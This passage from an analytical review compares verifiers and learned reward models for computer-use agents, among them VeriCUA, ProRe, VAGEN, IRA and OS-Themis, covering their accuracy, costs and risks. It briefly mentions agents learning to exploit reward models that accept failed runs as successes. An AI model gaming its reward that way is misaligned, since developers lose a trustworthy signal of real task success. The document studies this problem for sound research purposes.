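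Most of the training gain came from imitation. Agreement on OSWorld rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after the Judge learned from Kimi-K2.6's examples, and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may come from tasks the Judge saw in training. The researchers kept training and test runs separate, but don't say whether the runs came from different tasks. A Judge that had learned where a setting is could reuse that knowledge on OSWorld, but not on a phone.

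### Nine more tasks

To test VeriCUA as a reward, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 206 OSWorld tasks that each use one application, and held out 74 tasks that use several applications. They measured Pass@4, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in four attempts. The table shows task counts converted from the published percentages.

| Reward in training | Training tasks (of 206) | Held-out tasks (of 74) | All (of 280) | Pass@4, all |
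|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 13 | 123 | 43.9% |
| ZeroGUI (reads screenshots) | 112 | 15 | 127 | 45.4% |
| VeriCUA, untrained Judge | 113 | 15 | 128 | 45.7% |
| VeriCUA, trained Judge | 115 | 17 | 132 | 47.1% |

On the held-out tasks, the trained Judge's reward raised Pass@4 from 17.6% to 23.0%, a gain of four tasks. Even if the agent gained four tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. The overall net gain of nine tasks would be convincing if the agent had lost none, but not if it had gained 15 and lost 6. The paper doesn't report how many it gained and lost. Using the trained Judge instead of the untrained one added four tasks, which is well within noise. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

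The order in the table is still what you would expect if better verdicts train better agents, and a larger experiment supports this. Cui and colleagues trained a different agent on 6,000 generated tasks with rewards from their own interactive verifier, VAGEN. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, or about 43 more tasks. That was 3.8 points higher than with the next best reward.

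VeriCUA's experiment provides little evidence about inspection, because the trained Judge called the Probe on only 4.3% of runs. For the rest, the Judge determined the agent's reward from the record alone. The reward schedule encourages the Judge to skip the Probe whenever it is fairly confident.

Most of the errors in those rewards are failures that the trained Judge accepted as successes. These errors are dangerous because an agent can learn to exploit them, as the web agents showed. The paper highlights a drop in missed successes, from 10.0% with the untrained Judge to 4.6% with the trained one. But the trained Judge disagreed with the success check on 18.6% of runs. Missed successes and unfinished verdicts can explain at most 5 of those percentage points, so the rest must be failures that it accepted.

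The VeriCUA experiments also did not include an agent trained on OSWorld's own success checks, which would have shown how much room for improvement the learned reward left. Shi and colleagues made this comparison with their Interactive Reward Agent (IRA). An agent trained on the checks solved 34.9% of OSWorld tasks, and one trained on IRA's verdicts solved 34.0%. A third agent, trained with IRA on generated tasks that had no checks, solved 33.5%.

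### Inspection without training

Several systems inspect the machine using only prompted models. The earliest here is *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), built mainly for phones. After an agent has tried to take two photos, for example, a general model writes a new task, "retrieve newly taken photos", and a second agent carries it out. The general model then compares what the two agents found. Finding evidence is often easier than doing the original task. In tests on AndroidWorld, one agent completed 67% of these probing tasks and 54% of ordinary ones, and the probing tasks took less than half as many steps.

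VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's reasoning, which might contain false claims. VAGEN then looks at earlier screenshots, and only then at the machine itself, where it can click, run commands and run short programs.

IRA lists conditions for success and then examines files, settings and windows with tools made for each. It scores a run by the share of conditions that hold and counts any score above 0.8 as success. With five conditions or fewer, all must hold, but with six, a run can pass even if one fails.

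All three studies, and VeriCUA's own, allow a comparison between judging with and without inspection.

| System | Model that judges | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe, phone tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| VAGEN, desktop tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| IRA, desktop tasks | GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| VeriCUA, desktop tasks | Trained 4B Judge | 74.1 | 82.0 |

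The gains range from 4 to 8 points. VAGEN's comparison is the cleanest, because Cui and colleagues removed only the tools for interacting with the machine. IRA's baseline received just the first and last screenshots, so part of IRA's gain may come from a more careful procedure. VeriCUA's Judge had learned to rely on a Probe, so a Judge trained without one might score higher than 74.1%.

Choosing what to inspect seems to matter as much as being able to inspect it. In ProRe, adding a second agent with a generic request for "key states" raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Letting the general model write a specific probing task added 1.9 more. On a benchmark of about 116 tasks, these gains amount to one or two runs each, so they only weakly support VeriCUA's main idea. IRA provides better support. When Shi and colleagues let Qwen3.6 explore the screen without a list of conditions, it rejected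 many more of the runs that had succeeded. They suggest that it treated its own failure to find evidence as proof that the agent had failed.

VeriCUA's comparison includes VAGEN but not ProRe or IRA. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, VAGEN reached 65.3% on OSWorld, compared with 73.7% for the untrained VeriCUA. But VAGEN had to inspect the machine with that small model, while VeriCUA used a separate 35-billion-parameter Probe.

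### Making better use of the record

If most errors come from poor reasoning about visible evidence, a better procedure for reading that evidence could help without interacting with the computer. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the Qwen ToolRM) divides the reading among four prompted roles. A selector picks the steps that the task depends on, and a verifier compares the screenshots before and after each one. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence, and a judge makes the final decision.

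OS-Themis was tested on 1,409 runs from phones, websites and three desktop systems, about half of them successful. It judged 88.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 79.6% for ZeroGUI, which used the same 235-billion-parameter model and looked at the last two screenshots. That gain is as large as any in the table above. OS-Themis did better on phones (92.3% against 82.5%) and the web (92.1% against 84.7%), but slightly worse on Windows.

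The reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. Li and colleagues prefer this tradeoff for reinforcement learning, where accepting failed runs does the most harm. Without the final judge, a run passed only if the verifier approved every selected step, and recall fell to 5% because agents often make mistakes and recover. VeriCUA also requires every check to pass, but its checks are meant to describe the final state, not the intermediate steps.

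The Universal Verifier, from Microsoft and Browserbase, also reads the record. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* attributes about half of the verifier's improvement to better rubrics, the lists of criteria for judging a run. A language model writes each rubric from the task alone, because the researchers found that a model that has seen the run tends to write criteria that fit whatever the agent did. The model then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones, so evidence from the middle of a long run isn't lost. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, which no rubric could list beforehand.

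VeriCUA's Judge writes its checks and gives its first verdict in one answer, with the agent's record in view, a practice this study warns against. One example checklist that the researchers gave to GPT-5.4 is for a task to find how many reviews a shop received in April 2023, and a check requires the total to be 351. That number isn't in the task, so it must have come from a run or a known answer. If an agent had applied the wrong filter, a check based on its run could confirm the wrong total.

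Writing good rubrics is also hard to automate. A human expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to raise the Universal Verifier's agreement with people to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. An AI research agent starting from scratch took a day and levelled off at around 0.55. When the agent started from the expert's version, it improved on that version.

None of these studies compares careful reading of the record with live inspection on the same runs. A reward model could combine the two by inspecting the computer only when the record doesn't show whether a criterion was met.

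### The price of a verdict

Inspection takes far more computation than reading two screenshots. With GPT-5.5, IRA used a median of 14,900 tokens per verdict, compared with about 3,000 for the same model without tools. The mean was 59,500, so a few long inspections account for most of the tokens. ProRe costs about 6 cents per task. At that price, the 43,200 verdicts in a typical OpenWebRL training run would cost about $2,600, nearly five times OpenWebRL's bill for GPT-4.1.

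VeriCUA used 48–60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples. This count excludes the Judge's tokens; including them would favour VeriCUA further, because its Judge is much cheaper to run than GPT-5.4. A "1B" VeriCUA has a one-billion-parameter Judge, but it also relies on a Probe with 32 or 35 billion parameters. On OSWorld, however, the 4B Judge did as well with a 4-billion-parameter Probe as with the larger one (82.1% agreement), so a developer could run both parts on modest hardware.

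Developers also pay in machine time. They have to keep each computer running, in the state the agent left it, until the verdict arrives.

### When the Probe changes the evidence

A Probe that opens menus and closes dialogs can alter the result it is checking. VeriCUA instructs its Probe not to modify anything, but nothing enforces this. The researchers protect the labels by recording the success check's result before the Probe starts. However, if a second round is needed, it starts from the state in which the first round left the computer.

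Shi and colleagues instead ran the success check after the inspection. When the judges only read screenshots, 171 of the 321 runs passed the check. After IRA's inspections with GPT-5.5, 152 passed. If IRA had spoiled 19 good results and then rejected them, it would have received credit for 19 correct verdicts. Without that credit, its accuracy would fall from 86.9% to 81.0%, still above the 78.5% for screenshots alone. Repeating an agent's actions can also produce a different result, so the inspections may have caused only part of the drop.

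To avoid this uncertainty in VeriCUA's tests, the researchers repeated each agent's actions six times and kept only runs that ended with the same result and nearly the same screenshots. This gives every judge a fresh and faithful copy of the final state, but the tests exclude the unstable final states that led the researchers to allow only one attempt in training.

Cui and colleagues ran several verification attempts on one machine and took a majority vote. They told VAGEN not to change any important evidence and used another language model to enforce this. Accuracy rose, and it rose almost as much without the restriction, which suggests that inspections seldom do serious damage. If so, VeriCUA's Judge could perhaps learn from several attempts per state after all. The risk is greater on a user's own computer, because restoring a copy can't undo an accidental purchase or deletion.

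### Agreement with a faulty check

Except where human labels are mentioned, all these systems count a verdict as right when it matches a programmed check. Such checks can be wrong on desktops, as they are on the web. Cui and colleagues had two people review 361 OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers found no failures among the runs the checks accepted, but agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 rejected runs had succeeded. In one of these, the agent changed the browser's language to Korean with a command instead of through the menus. In another, it named a photograph "Mount Huashan.jpg", a spelling missing from the check's list.

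A perfect judge would therefore have matched the checks on only about 91% of these runs. VAGEN's agreement was 83.1% with the checks and 92.9% with the human labels. VeriCUA's 82.0% on OSWorld may likewise understate how often it is right, though it judged runs from different agents.

The checks matter more for VeriCUA than for VAGEN because VeriCUA also learned from them. If the checks regularly reject unusual solutions, the Judge may learn to reject those solutions too, which would raise its agreement score. On WebArena-Verified, some of the corrected checks require a particular browser request or answer format that the Judge can't infer from the task. This could partly explain its low agreement there.

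The paper reports no human review of VeriCUA's verdicts. For IRA, Shi and colleagues asked people to judge 100 runs on newly generated tasks, and IRA's verdicts matched theirs on 94. A similar review of VeriCUA's phone and web verdicts, starting with those that contradict the checks, would show whether its small gains there come from weak transfer or faulty labels.
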